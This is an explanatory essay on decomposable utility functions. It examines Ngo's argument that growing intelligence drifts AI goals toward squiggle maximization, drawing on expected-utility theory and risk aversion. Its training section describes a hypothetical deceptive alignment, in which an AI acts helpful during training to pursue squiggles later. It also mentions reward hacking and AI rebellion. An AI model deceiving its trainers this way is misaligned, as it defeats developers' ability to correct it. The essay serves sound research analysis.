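# Decomposable goals in advanced AI and the argument that they lead to a universe filled with one thing

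## What it means for a goal to be decomposable

A goal is decomposable if the value it gives to a whole is the sum of the values it gives to each part separately. For example, a shopkeeper's goal of taking as much money as possible this year is decomposable into days, because the year's value to her is the sum of each day's takings. If she instead wanted her takings never to fall two days in a row, her goal would not be decomposable into days, because the value of one day's takings would depend on the takings of earlier days.

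Economists have studied decomposability for decades, mostly under the name "separability". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, brought it into a debate about AI risk in a 2024 essay, *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment*. The essay reconstructs an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, that very intelligent systems will tend towards simple goals, that simple goals are decomposable, and that the best way to serve such a goal is to fill the universe with copies of one small pattern. The argument depends heavily on what "decomposable" means, and in particular on which parts the value is summed over.

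### Utility functions, possible worlds and lotteries

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the idea with a renter choosing between two flats. One is small and central and costs £800 a month. The other is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. The renter gives the central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, for a total of −2. The suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1, for a total of 0, so she prefers that one.

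Strictly speaking, a utility function assigns numbers to possible worlds rather than to flats. A possible world is one complete way things could turn out. The renter's numbers work only if we pretend that she cares about nothing except her flat, so that knowing which flat she has is enough to know how good the world is.

Often an agent doesn't know which world its choice will bring about. Suppose the renter signs up with an agency that will assign her one of the two flats, each with probability one half. She now faces a lottery, which is a set of possible worlds with a probability for each. The standard way to value a lottery is by its expected utility, which is found by multiplying each world's utility by its probability and adding the results. Here the expected utility is ½ × (−2) + ½ × 0 = −1.

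The renter got −2 for the central flat by adding up features of a single outcome, and −1 for the lottery by adding up alternative outcomes, only one of which will happen.

### When value adds up and when it doesn't

Split an outcome into parts x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. A utility function is additively separable over those parts, or decomposable, if

U(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

In other words, each part has its own scoring rule that depends on that part alone, and the utility of the whole is the sum of the scores. When the parts are different things that the agent values, such as size and location, they are called the components of its goal. A weight is a number that multiplies a component's score before the scores are added, as in w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂). Folding the weights into the scores, as the renter did, gives the same total as writing them out. Possible worlds also have weights,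 which are their probabilities.

The classic example of a goal that isn't decomposable is wanting a matching pair of shoes. If someone values only complete pairs, having no shoes or just one is worth 0 to him, and having both is worth 1. No two scoring rules, one for each shoe, can add up to these values. Because adding a left shoe to nothing changes nothing, having a left shoe must score the same as not having one. The same goes for the right shoe, so the scores for the pair add up to 0 instead of 1.

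In cases less obvious than shoes, we can test whether the ranking of one part depends on the others. *Separability* (Weirich, 2015) calls a part that passes this test separable, and notes that measurement theorists call the same idea "decomposability". It describes a diner who prefers ham to beef whether or not the sandwich has cheese, and prefers having cheese whichever meat is in it. Her ranking of one ingredient never depends on the other, so each is separable. Any additive utility function passes this test, but passing it for single parts doesn't guarantee additivity. For example, a renter might prefer a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when the rent is £500, but prefer the beach flat when the rent is £400. These preferences don't show that her ranking of any single feature depends on the others, but her ranking of size and location taken together changes with the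 rent.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that ruling out flips of this sort is exactly what additivity requires. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the theorem, take an agent who can rank any two outcomes and whose rankings never run in a circle. A sum of separate scores can represent those rankings if and only if the ranking of any group of parts stays the same however one fills in the rest. (At least three parts have to matter to the agent, and there is a further technical condition for very large sets of outcomes.)

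Additive goals also take much less information to write down. In the textbook's example, an agent cares about ten independent yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer them all, so recording the agent's utilities in full may take 1,024 numbers. If the utilities are additive, twenty are enough, one for each yes and one for each no. Ngo's claim that more decomposable goals are simpler relies on this kind of reduction.

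Whether a goal is decomposable depends on how one divides the outcome into parts, so a claim that a goal is decomposable is incomplete unless it names them. The shoe-wearer's goal is decomposable if the parts are pairs of shoes, but not if they are individual shoes. If one treats the entire outcome as a single part, every goal is trivially decomposable and the term is meaningless. A bad division can also count the same thing twice. The renter has already counted her commute under location. If she adds "short commute" and "can get up later" as separate items, each worth +1 for the central flat and −1 for the suburban one, the central flat rises from −2 to 0, the suburban flat drops from 0 to −2, and her decision reverses.

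### Ngo's four kinds of decomposability

Ngo names four sorts of parts over which a goal might add up: moments of time, regions of space, possible worlds, and features.

A goal can be decomposable over time. Someone who cares only about pleasure, and wants as much of it as possible, can score each day and add up the scores. The total is still a sum if she gives later days less weight, for example by counting a unit of pleasure tomorrow as half a unit today and a unit the day after as a quarter. Simple addition fails for a person who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, because the value of wine on Thursday depends on what he drank on Wednesday. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers including in the description of each day whether he had wine the day before. That may well restore the sum, but the parts are then no longer really single days.

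A goal can be decomposable across space. For example, a forester who wants as many living trees as possible can count the trees in each hectare separately and add up the counts. This doesn't work if the goal is for every native species to survive somewhere, because a second hectare of oaks adds little once the first is safe.

*Features.* Ngo's example is the goal of writing a novel that is well reviewed, bestselling and beautiful. The goal is decomposable over these features if the novelist would score the reviews, sales and beauty separately and judge the book by the total. It isn't decomposable if she would count an ugly bestseller as a complete failure, or if good reviews stop mattering to her once the book sells.

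*Possible worlds.* The parts are the different ways things might go, and the sum is the expected utility that the renter worked out for her lottery. The usual defence of adding across possible worlds relies on the independence axiom, the rule that a preference between two lotteries must not change when both are mixed with the same third lottery.

Possible worlds differ from the other items in this list because they exclude each other. Times, places and features are all parts of one outcome, so they exist together and can interact, as a left shoe does with a right one. If the agency assigns the renter the central flat, she does not also have the suburban flat, so the two cannot clash or complement each other in her life.

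A goal can therefore add up across possible worlds without adding up across the parts of a world. Suppose the shoe-wearer is offered two lotteries, each settled by a coin toss. In lottery A, heads gives him both shoes and tails gives him nothing. In lottery B, heads gives him the left shoe and tails gives him the right. Each lottery offers a 50% chance of a left shoe and a 50% chance of a right one, so an agent whose utility added up over shoes would be indifferent between them. But to the shoe-wearer, lottery A is worth half a pair and lottery B is worth nothing. He works out these values by adding across possible worlds, and he is still an orthodox maximizer of expected utility.

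Conversely, a goal can be additive across space but not across possible worlds. For example, a forester might add up the trees in each hectare but always pick the plan with the best worst case.

A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives conditions for getting from one kind of adding to the other when the parts are people. Suppose that each person values lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then society's utility, on suitable scales, must be the sum of its members' utilities. The textbook shows how this rules out any concern for equality. Suppose a coin toss decides whether four people get (0, 20, 0, 20) or (20, 0, 20, 0). Each person expects 10, so each is indifferent between the coin toss and a sure 10 for everyone, and society must be indifferent as well. The two unequal distributions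 are presumably as good as each other, so each must be exactly as good as the equal one.

Anyone who thinks the equal distribution is better has to drop an assumption. For those who want to keep expected utility, the textbook suggests dropping the assumption that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The shoe-wearer rejects the counterpart of that assumption when he prefers lottery A even though neither shoe, considered alone, has a better chance in it. Expected utility does not imply that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts without this extra premise, and the premise is plainly false for shoes.

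### Additive does not mean linear

Ngo calls the goals he discusses "linearly decomposable", meaning that one evaluates them by adding together evaluations of many separate pieces. The word "linearly" can be misleading, because a decomposable goal need not be linear in quantity, with each further unit worth as much as the last.

The function U(x, y) = log(x) + log(y), where x and y are amounts of two goods, is additive because it sums a separate score for each good. But with natural logarithms, going from 1 unit of x to 2 adds about 0.69, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.01. Some components level off completely. If the score for x equals x up to 10 units and stays at 10 after that, the eleventh unit adds nothing. A component is satiable if it gains little or nothing from resources beyond some amount, and an additive function can include satiable components.

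The logarithmic goal also shows why the distinction between sure outcomes and lotteries matters. The utility function log(x) + log(y) is additive and the product xy is not, but they rank sure outcomes in the same order because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Choices between sure outcomes therefore can't reveal which of the two functions an agent has. The difference appears when the agent chooses between two units of each good for certain and a coin toss between one unit of each and four units of each. An agent with the logarithmic utility is indifferent, while an agent with the product utility takes the coin toss, which has an expected utility of (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, compared with 4 for the certain option.

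Ngo contrasts features that have fixed marginal utility (the utility added by one more unit) with features that are substitutes for each other. This wording is imprecise because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, perfect substitutes do have fixed marginal utility. With the utility function x + 2y, two units of x can always replace one unit of y, and another unit of x always adds 1 while another unit of y always adds 2. Ngo presumably meant imperfect substitutes, where having plenty of one thing makes the other matter less. Such features can make it impossible to score each one separately and add up the scores. Decomposability doesn't require fixed marginal utility, though. An author who cares less and less about each further thousand copies sold can still judge her novel by adding up points.

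### Broad scope, tiling and squiggles

A goal is broadly scoped if it applies over a very large region, such as everything the agent could ever reach. Wanting every desk in the galaxy to be tidy for all time is a broad goal, unlike wanting one tidy desk. Tiling means filling the available universe with copies of one pattern. In 2008, Yudkowsky described an AI with the goal of increasing the number of smiles "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces".

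The best-known example of tiling involves paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. According to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the idea, on a mailing list, and has since said he meant a different scenario, in which humans give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to them. The newer name, squiggle maximizer, is therefore used for a hypothetical AI that tiles the universe with some small pattern of no value to humans.

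LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky helped to edit, defines the goal more exactly. The agent's utility is proportional to the total number of seconds that paperclips exist, summed over all paperclips and the whole history of the universe. A hundred paperclips that last one second each are worth as much as one paperclip that lasts a hundred seconds, regardless of where they are or how many others already exist. So the goal adds up over space and time, it is linear in quantity, and its scope could hardly be broader. The agent also chooses the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, so the goal adds up across possible worlds too.

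## The argument from simple goals to a tiled universe

Ngo's essay, published in July 2024, offers a reason why an AI might become something like a paperclip maximizer without anyone asking for paperclips. It is about inner misalignment, in which a system comes out of training with a goal its developers never intended, even though they rewarded the right behaviour. (Outer misalignment is the more obvious mistake of rewarding the wrong thing, like the programmers in Bostrom's story.) The argument runs as follows:

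1. To become more intelligent, a system has to compress its representations, which means storing what it knows in a shorter form.
2. Goals are representations too, so the same pressure makes them simpler.
3. The simplest goals are highly decomposable and broadly scoped, and such goals resemble squiggle maximization.
4. Therefore, as AIs become more intelligent, their goals drift towards squiggle maximization.

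Ngo describes this argument as the version of Yudkowsky's case that he wishes he had known a few years earlier. He doesn't endorse it, and he doesn't claim that it is new or that Yudkowsky would endorse it. The essay mainly gives the case in favour because he kept most of the objections for two later posts, though commenters raised many in the meantime.

### Do smarter minds have simpler representations?

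Ngo's working definition of intelligence is the ability to find patterns in the world and take advantage of them. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat" and whatever details don't fit the usual pattern, instead of every pixel. Scientists do the same on a larger scale. A table of the planets' positions every night for a century would fill a thick book, but anyone who knows Newton's laws and the planets' positions and velocities on one night can work out nearly all of it.

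File compression works on the same principle. Ngo names the computer scientist Marcus Hutter as the most prominent advocate of the idea that intelligence is a matter of compression. Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and created a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks the success of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data, vindicated Hutter. But Ngo's claim doesn't depend on any one method. Scientists have made breakthroughs in debates, in dreams and alone at their desks, and each time they ended up with a shorter description of the evidence. Ngo expects strong forces to compress a superintelligence's representations too, whether in training, during reasoning, or through some technique nobody has invented yet.

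However, smarter minds also represent more things. One commenter pointed out that the mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact representation of calculus than the commenter does, but Tao also knows a lot of other mathematics that the commenter can't represent at all. The same seems true of goals. A dog's goals are more complex than a paramecium's, a human's are more complex than a dog's, and Tao wants to prove theorems whose statements most people couldn't follow. If each representation gets shorter while the number of representations grows, their total length may well increase.

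Another commenter considered whether greater intelligence could rescue the argument by making simpler goals available, but saw no reason to expect a net movement towards simplicity. A smarter mind draws finer distinctions, so it can form some very simple goals that a weaker mind could not have conceived of, but it can also form new complicated ones. The commenter's conclusion seems right, unless something else favours the simple goals.

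Compression may also stop being useful. A mind with plenty of storage gains nothing by shortening its representations if that makes them less accurate. Ngo acknowledges that the link between intelligence and compression may break down as AIs become arbitrarily intelligent, and he draws his conclusion only if the link holds.

### Do goals shrink along with beliefs?

Even if intelligence compresses an AI's picture of the world, its goals might stay as they were. A householder who learns that heat is the motion of molecules still wants a warm house, though she can now describe what she wants in better terms. One commenter made the general objection that when a mind's beliefs change, it translates its goal into the new terms as faithfully as it can, and the translation need not be shorter than the original.

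Ngo's reply starts from the truism that an AI has to represent its goals somehow. His main claim is that no clean line separates goals from beliefs. In humans, he says, having the goal of achieving X is often roughly the same as having a deep-rooted belief that X would be good. He reports that his own brain tries hard to simplify his moral goals, much as it simplifies his beliefs, so he assumes by default that a pressure towards simplicity would act on both.

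The commenter also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Ngo answered that this thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. If goals and beliefs were uncorrelated, a superintelligence would be just as likely as a human to have goals about souls or phlogiston (a substance chemists once thought burning materials released). Ngo is surely right, but goals could depend on beliefs in this way without getting any simpler.

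Several readers thought good compression should preserve a goal, since the point of compressing something is to be able to get it back. One reply in the comments was that compression preserves the structure of the data a system has already seen but constrains new cases much more loosely. Two goals can therefore lead to the same choices in every situation an AI has faced, but to different choices about what to do with a galaxy.

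The evidence on both sides of this dispute is mostly introspection, which is weak evidence about neural networks. The same commenter asked Ngo whether his moral goals were simpler than in childhood, and answered "definitely not" for themselves, because each increase in wisdom had brought a deeper appreciation of detail. Ngo's report about his own brain supports the opposite view.

### What makes a goal simple

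Ngo thinks decomposable goals are simpler because an agent can evaluate each part without keeping track of how the parts interact. People dispute whether the saving in the ten-question example carries over to the goals a network learns. He adds that a goal is more decomposable if its parts are smaller, which is why his squiggles are molecular. One can check whether a cube a nanometre across contains a certain arrangement of atoms, but nobody could measure the freedom or justice in it, even in principle.

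His case for broad scope is less intuitive. He argues that a broader goal may be simpler to specify. An agent with the goal of making as many squiggles as possible in this room would seem to gain nothing from further resources once the room is full. But a full definition of "this room" would have to cover whether the doorway counts and what happens if someone knocks down a wall, which would involve a good deal of detail about human customs. "In our lightcone", meaning roughly the region that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach, is far larger but has a much shorter definition.

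An earlier version of the essay used goals with no limit, which look even simpler. Ngo changed it after the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational choice, which suggests they have some hidden complexity. Ngo also credits Alex Zhu with noticing that even "in our lightcone" gets complicated if there are many universes. He calls arguments of this sort "inherently very vague and speculative" and says he only wants to make the conclusion plausible.

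The room example shows that a limit can be hard to define simply when it relies on a human concept. But other limits are simple. "Make ten squiggles" is at least as short as "make as many squiggles as possible in our lightcone", and it avoids the difficulty about doorways. To conclude that an AI would have a goal that can always use more resources, Ngo needs a reason why caps on quantity would be rare, and simplicity alone doesn't seem to provide one.

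### Why training might not correct the drift

One objection is that developers would notice an AI that had started making squiggles and train it to stop. Ngo agrees that training incentives are the most obvious force against the drift, but his answer relies on deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training as a strategy for getting something else later. An AI that understands its situation may realize that making squiggles now would lower its reward, and that humans will trust it with more if it is helpful. If it cares about the long run, the best way to get squiggles later is to be helpful now. The same reasoning applies to nearly any broadly scoped goal, so AIs with very different goals might all behave identically.

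Developers commonly use regularization, a pressure in training that favours simpler networks. Ngo expects it to reinforce the bad goal while the AI is acting well, though one might hope it would clear away a goal that never affects behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training maximizes reward minus one point per unit of complexity, and that two AIs each earn a reward of 100. The first wants what its developers want, a goal that takes 30 units to store, so it scores 70. The second wants squiggles, a goal that takes 2 units, and is helpful only for strategic reasons. It scores 98, so training favours it. If Ngo is right, an AI could start out with exactly the goal its developers hoped for and gradually become a squiggle maximizer without any change in its behaviour.

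The example is too favorable to the squiggle maximizer, though. To be helpful, the squiggle maximizer also needs those 30 units of information about what its developers want, stored as a belief instead of a goal. Its score is then 68, and it loses. Ngo could answer that any capable AI needs a detailed model of human wishes, whatever its goals are. But then the first AI can also store its goal compactly, as an instruction to do what people want according to that model, and its complicated goal no longer carries much of a penalty.

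The argument also applies only to an AI whose behaviour depends very little on its goals. If an AI told the truth because it valued honesty, and that value weakened slightly, it would sometimes lie and lose reward, and training would strengthen the value again. Behaving well for strategic reasons does shield an AI's goals from correction, but Ngo's argument includes no estimate of how likely an AI is to start doing so before training has given it goals that people would be happy with.

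### Utilitarians and hedonium

Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which complex goals might give way to simple ones. Ngo's example is utilitarians, who have tried to simplify their own morality. They hold that the right action is whichever produces the most welfare, and they come to see older values such as honesty, dignity and kindness as rules of thumb for producing welfare, or as special cases of it. They mostly behave as they did before in everyday life, but may choose very differently in an unfamiliar situation, such as a philosopher's thought experiment.

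Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo ranks their theories by how much they give up for simplicity:

- Objective list theories keep a whole list of things that are good for people, and have to specify each one.
- Preference theories replace the list with whatever people prefer. They are simpler, but a preference that seems meaningless counts as much as any other, and somebody still has to define "preference".
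- Hedonic theories count only pleasure.

Some extreme hedonic utilitarians don't care whether pleasure occurs in human minds, and talk of filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If neuroscientists find the smallest circuit that can feel pleasure, this goal will amount to squiggle maximization with that circuit as the squiggle. Ngo suggests that AIs might develop similar motivations for similar reasons, though with a squiggle that even fewer people would like.

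Ngo also says, without giving figures, that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, and calls this a "somewhat worrying datapoint". One commenter replied that very few philosophers favour maximizing hedonium, and another asked whether chimps are more utilitarian than ants. Ngo accepted that most self-described hedonic utilitarians are not fully committed to the theory, but still found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. Their concern shows that an intelligent mind can reason its way to a goal of this kind, which makes the idea less outlandish. But if humans had a strong trend towards simplicity, one would expect more than a small minority of professional ethicists to hold such goals.

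### One decomposable component may be enough

A commenter who doubted that the argument was Yudkowsky's suggested a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Suppose an AI has many motivations, most of them complicated. If any of them is decomposable, the AI will look for the best way to satisfy it, and "if numbers matter", so that more copies count for more, the best way will presumably be to make a great many copies of something microscopic. The commenter compared this to CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which an AI learned to collect points instead of finishing the race.

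This version doesn't depend on intelligence simplifying an AI's goals. Human-like values plus one component that counts copies would be enough, as long as that component had enough weight to affect how the AI used its resources. The commenter also recalled a tweet in which Yudkowsky said that an AI that wants to tile the universe with sixteen things wipes out humanity just as surely as one that wants to tile it with one.

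Ngo replied that he had never assumed a single goal, and that his argument works equally well for an AI with many. He was trying to explain why any of an AI's goals would be of the tiling sort. That is a fair answer, and it shows a gap in the shorter version, which starts from an AI that already has a component with no limit on how many copies are worth having, and gives no reason to expect one.

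### What Yudkowsky said

The size of the squiggles matters much less to Yudkowsky, whose answers to Ngo appear in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that they could just as well be big and complicated, like giant mechanical clocks. His argument depends on their having no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective", meaning even to someone willing to find value in very alien ways of life.

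He then added that he does think small squiggles are more likely than chance. Many goals give one point for each thing of a certain kind, and an agent with such a goal gets the most points by making each thing as small as it can be while still counting. If squiggles can be half the size, the same matter makes twice as many. People similarly don't make paperclips the size of skyscrapers, and they buy cookies for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, because that leaves more for other kinds of fun. But none of his later conclusions depend on this guess, since nickel squiggles as big as a solar system would be no more valuable than tiny ones.

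Ngo agreed that the particular kind of worthless goal isn't crucial. He uses molecular squiggles because they are so clearly worthless. He then asked roughly how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky put the odds at "maybe 1:3 against". He said that he had never considered the question before that day, and that 1 in 4 uncontrolled superintelligences spending most of their resources on tiny squiggles didn't sound off by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction.

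A probability of 1 in 4 can't go up tenfold, so it makes more sense to apply the error to the odds. If the equivalent odds of 1 to 3 are wrong by a factor of 100, the true odds could be anywhere between 1 to 300 (a probability of about 0.3%) and 100 to 3 (about 97%). We can conclude little from such a wide range except that he takes tiny squiggles seriously as an outcome.

Ngo also observed that clocks aren't very complicated, and asked how plausible it was that an AI's goals would be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how to organize civilization. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't shock him if they were far more complicated than human goals. He said training might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution and human learning did, and a significant fraction might survive when the AI reflects on them, though he thought the second step much less likely than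 the first. Alternatively, some odd, detailed noise might appear in the AI's first way of reflecting on its values and then become permanent.

Someone who relied on Ngo's argument from compression could hardly be so relaxed about complicated goals. In a separate exchange, Yudkowsky gives a different reason for worry. He doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend. If he is right, an AI's goals could be worthless to humans no matter how complicated they are. So the commenter who thought Ngo's argument didn't sound like Yudkowsky's seems to have had a point.

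### Which kind of decomposability each step needs

Ngo says little about one further step, from having a decomposable, broadly scoped goal to filling the universe with copies. The table lists this step separately, along with his claim about training.

| Claim | Decomposability it relies on | How one could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent systems have more compressed representations | None | Empirically |
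| The same pressure simplifies goals | None | Empirically |
| The simplest goals are highly decomposable and broadly scoped | Over features, times, places and possible worlds; over very small regions of space for molecular squiggles | Partly by mathematics, partly by studying what networks learn |
| Training does not correct the drift | None | Empirically |
| The best way to serve such a goal is tiling | Over space, with each further copy still adding value | By mathematics, once the goal is exact |

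Only the last claim is purely mathematical, and it has no bearing on which goals AIs will have. As in the commenter's shorter version, an AI with a squiggle-counting goal could tile the universe even if every claim about compression were false. Those claims could also all be true of an AI that never tiled anything, because its simple goal was to make ten squiggles.

A goal can add up value across possible worlds without making extra copies of the valued thing worth having. An AI whose only goal is for one particular oak tree to survive for a century would value each lottery by the probability that the tree survives, so its goal adds up across possible worlds. It might clear a great deal of land to protect the tree from fire, but it would have no reason to plant a second oak.

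## Adding up value across possible worlds

The main reason to expect an intelligent agent to add up value across possible worlds, as the AI with the oak tree does, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, published in 1944. They proved that anyone whose choices between lotteries obey four rules chooses as if maximizing expected utility. In symbols, the expected utility of a lottery over worlds x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

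EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The four rules, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
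- Independence: the agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any probability p above zero.

### How the axioms produce a sum

Suppose a traveller prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, and a week in Paris to staying at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, since these two numbers only fix the scale. By continuity, some gamble between Rome and home is exactly as good to her as Paris for certain. If that gamble gives her a ¾ chance of Rome, Paris gets a utility of ¾.

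Suppose we now offer her a raffle with a half chance of Paris and a half chance of staying at home. She is indifferent between Paris and a ¾ chance of Rome. By independence, she must remain indifferent when we mix each half and half with staying at home. So the raffle is as good as a ⅜ chance of Rome, which is also what the formula gives, since ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = ⅜. Any lottery over her three outcomes converts into a chance of Rome in this way, and she prefers whichever lottery converts into the larger chance. For example, she would trade the raffle, which is worth a 37.5% chance of Rome, for a 40% chance.

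The swap in the middle of this argument fails without independence. She might value Paris as much as a ¾ chance of Rome when she is sure of getting Paris, but value it less than that when it is one of the prizes in a raffle.

Her ¾ records which gambles she would accept, and she need not expect to enjoy Paris three quarters as much as Rome. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay that argues against the axiom, warns that people often confuse these two meanings of "utility". They then wrongly take the theorem to show that a rational agent averages how much it would enjoy each outcome.

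### When one world matters to another

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes a more general kind of goal, whose value need not add up across worlds. He imagines an AI that is unsure which universe it lives in and treats each candidate universe as a computer program. Its utility function gives a single score to the whole list of histories ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where E₁ is the history of the first program, and so on. If the AI's preferences about each universe don't depend on what happens in the others, a probability for each universe and a utility for each history are enough to represent them. Otherwise, representing them requires a score for the whole list.

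Dai illustrates the difference with three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and contains an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss. Someone who maximizes expected utility and cares only about the fruit has no reason to pay for the opaque box. But an agent with a more general goal might buy it to get different fruit in the two possible worlds.

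The pair (apple, orange) means that the agent gets an apple if the coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails. If the agent gives (apple, orange) and (orange, apple) a score of 1 each, and (apple, apple) and (orange, orange) a score of 0 each, these scores can't be the sum of separate scores for the heads world and the tails world. Taken together, the two mixed pairs contain one apple and one orange in each world, and so do the two matching pairs. Adding separate scores for each world would therefore give both sets the same total, but their totals are 2 and 0. The goal fails to decompose over worlds for the same reason that the shoe-wearer's goal fails to decompose over shoes.

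In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, also from 2009, Dai finds it clear that human preferences satisfy independence at least approximately, but is puzzled that they do. A reader objected that someone might prefer a Nintendo to a PlayStation if she is getting a Nintendo game, and the reverse if she is getting a PlayStation game. Dai replied that the console and the game belong to the same world, so the example doesn't count against scoring whole worlds separately.

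Dai also corrected his own example. An agent that obeys independence might still want an apple if the coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails, because its tastes differ between the two worlds. Independence only rules out preferring both mixed pairs to both matching pairs. Keeping worlds separate therefore gives each world its own scoring rule. Getting a single utility function multiplied by probabilities requires the further assumption that a given fruit is worth the same however the coin lands.

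Adding across possibilities turns into adding within a world in one case, that of indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or who one is in the world. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai suggests that the axiom doesn't make sense for this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a machine copies a collector and puts the original and the copy in separate rooms, each containing a painting. Each thinks there is a 50% chance of being in the left-hand room. But both rooms exist, so the collector may well care whether the two paintings are different, much as he would if they hung side by side.

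### Risk aversion, ordinary and otherwise

Ordinary risk aversion is compatible with adding up value across possible worlds, although Ngo mentions it, along with fairness, as a reason why a goal might not add up this way. Suppose someone starts with no money, and her utility is the square root of the dollars she has. A coin toss between $0 and $100 has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, which is the utility of $25 for certain. She is risk-averse, because she would rather have a sure $50, the average payout, than the coin toss. But she still values the coin toss by scoring each world, weighting the scores by probability and adding them.

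Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The hope is that a misaligned AI would then accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. An AI whose utility is the square root of its resources would choose the $40, since √40 is about 6.3 and half of √100 is 5. Its goal adds up across worlds, and it would still take more resources whenever it could do so without risk.

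The shape of a person's utility function can also make them look risk-averse when they aren't. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns a book he loves. He refuses to swap it for an even chance of getting three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk-averse, but the gambler says he is used to risk and has no use for a second copy.

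Some risk aversion is hard to explain through the value of outcomes. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If they maximize expected utility, and each further dollar is worth no more to them than the last, they must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount of money, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

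Buchak's own theory adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities. Take a lottery whose worse outcome has utility u₁ and whose better outcome has utility u₂, with probability p of the better one. Its value is

u₁ + r(p)(u₂ − u₁).

Here r is the agent's risk function, which never decreases as p goes up, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. If its utility is the number of dollars, a coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth $0 + ¼ × $100 = $25 to it.

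The square-root agent would pay the same price. The two agents agree about every lottery between nothing and a single prize, because both value it at p² times the prize. But a coin toss between $100 and $200 is worth about $146 to the square-root agent and $125 to Buchak's.

The theories differ in how they weight each world. When Buchak's agent faces $0 on heads and $100 on tails, the tails world gets a weight of ¼ and contributes 25 to the total. If the heads prize rises to $200, the tails world still pays $100, but it is now the worse of the two, so its weight rises to ¾ and it contributes 75. The agent therefore can't work out what the tails world contributes without knowing what happens on heads.

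One might suspect that some other scale would restore the sum. A famous example by the economist Maurice Allais shows that it can't always do so. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the options pay as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Risky million | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Modest long shot | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Big long shot | $0 | $5m | $0 |

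Most people prefer the sure million to the risky million, and the big long shot to the modest one. But within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options, and without that column the two choices are identical. No utilities can produce both preferences, because the first requires 11u($1m) to be greater than u($0) + 10u($5m) and the second requires it to be smaller.

Buchak's theory does allow both. For a lottery with several outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as the better one. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. With r(p) = p², the risky million is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than the sure million's 1. The big long shot is worth 0.1² × 2 =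 0.02, more than the modest one's 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* calls preferences like these, and another pattern named after Daniel Ellsberg, the standard objection to independence. *What is Risk Aversion?* illustrates Ellsberg's pattern with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Most people are equally confident of heads on either coin, yet many would pay more to bet on heads with the fair one. If they would also pay more to bet on tails with the fair coin, no assignment of probabilities can explain their choices.

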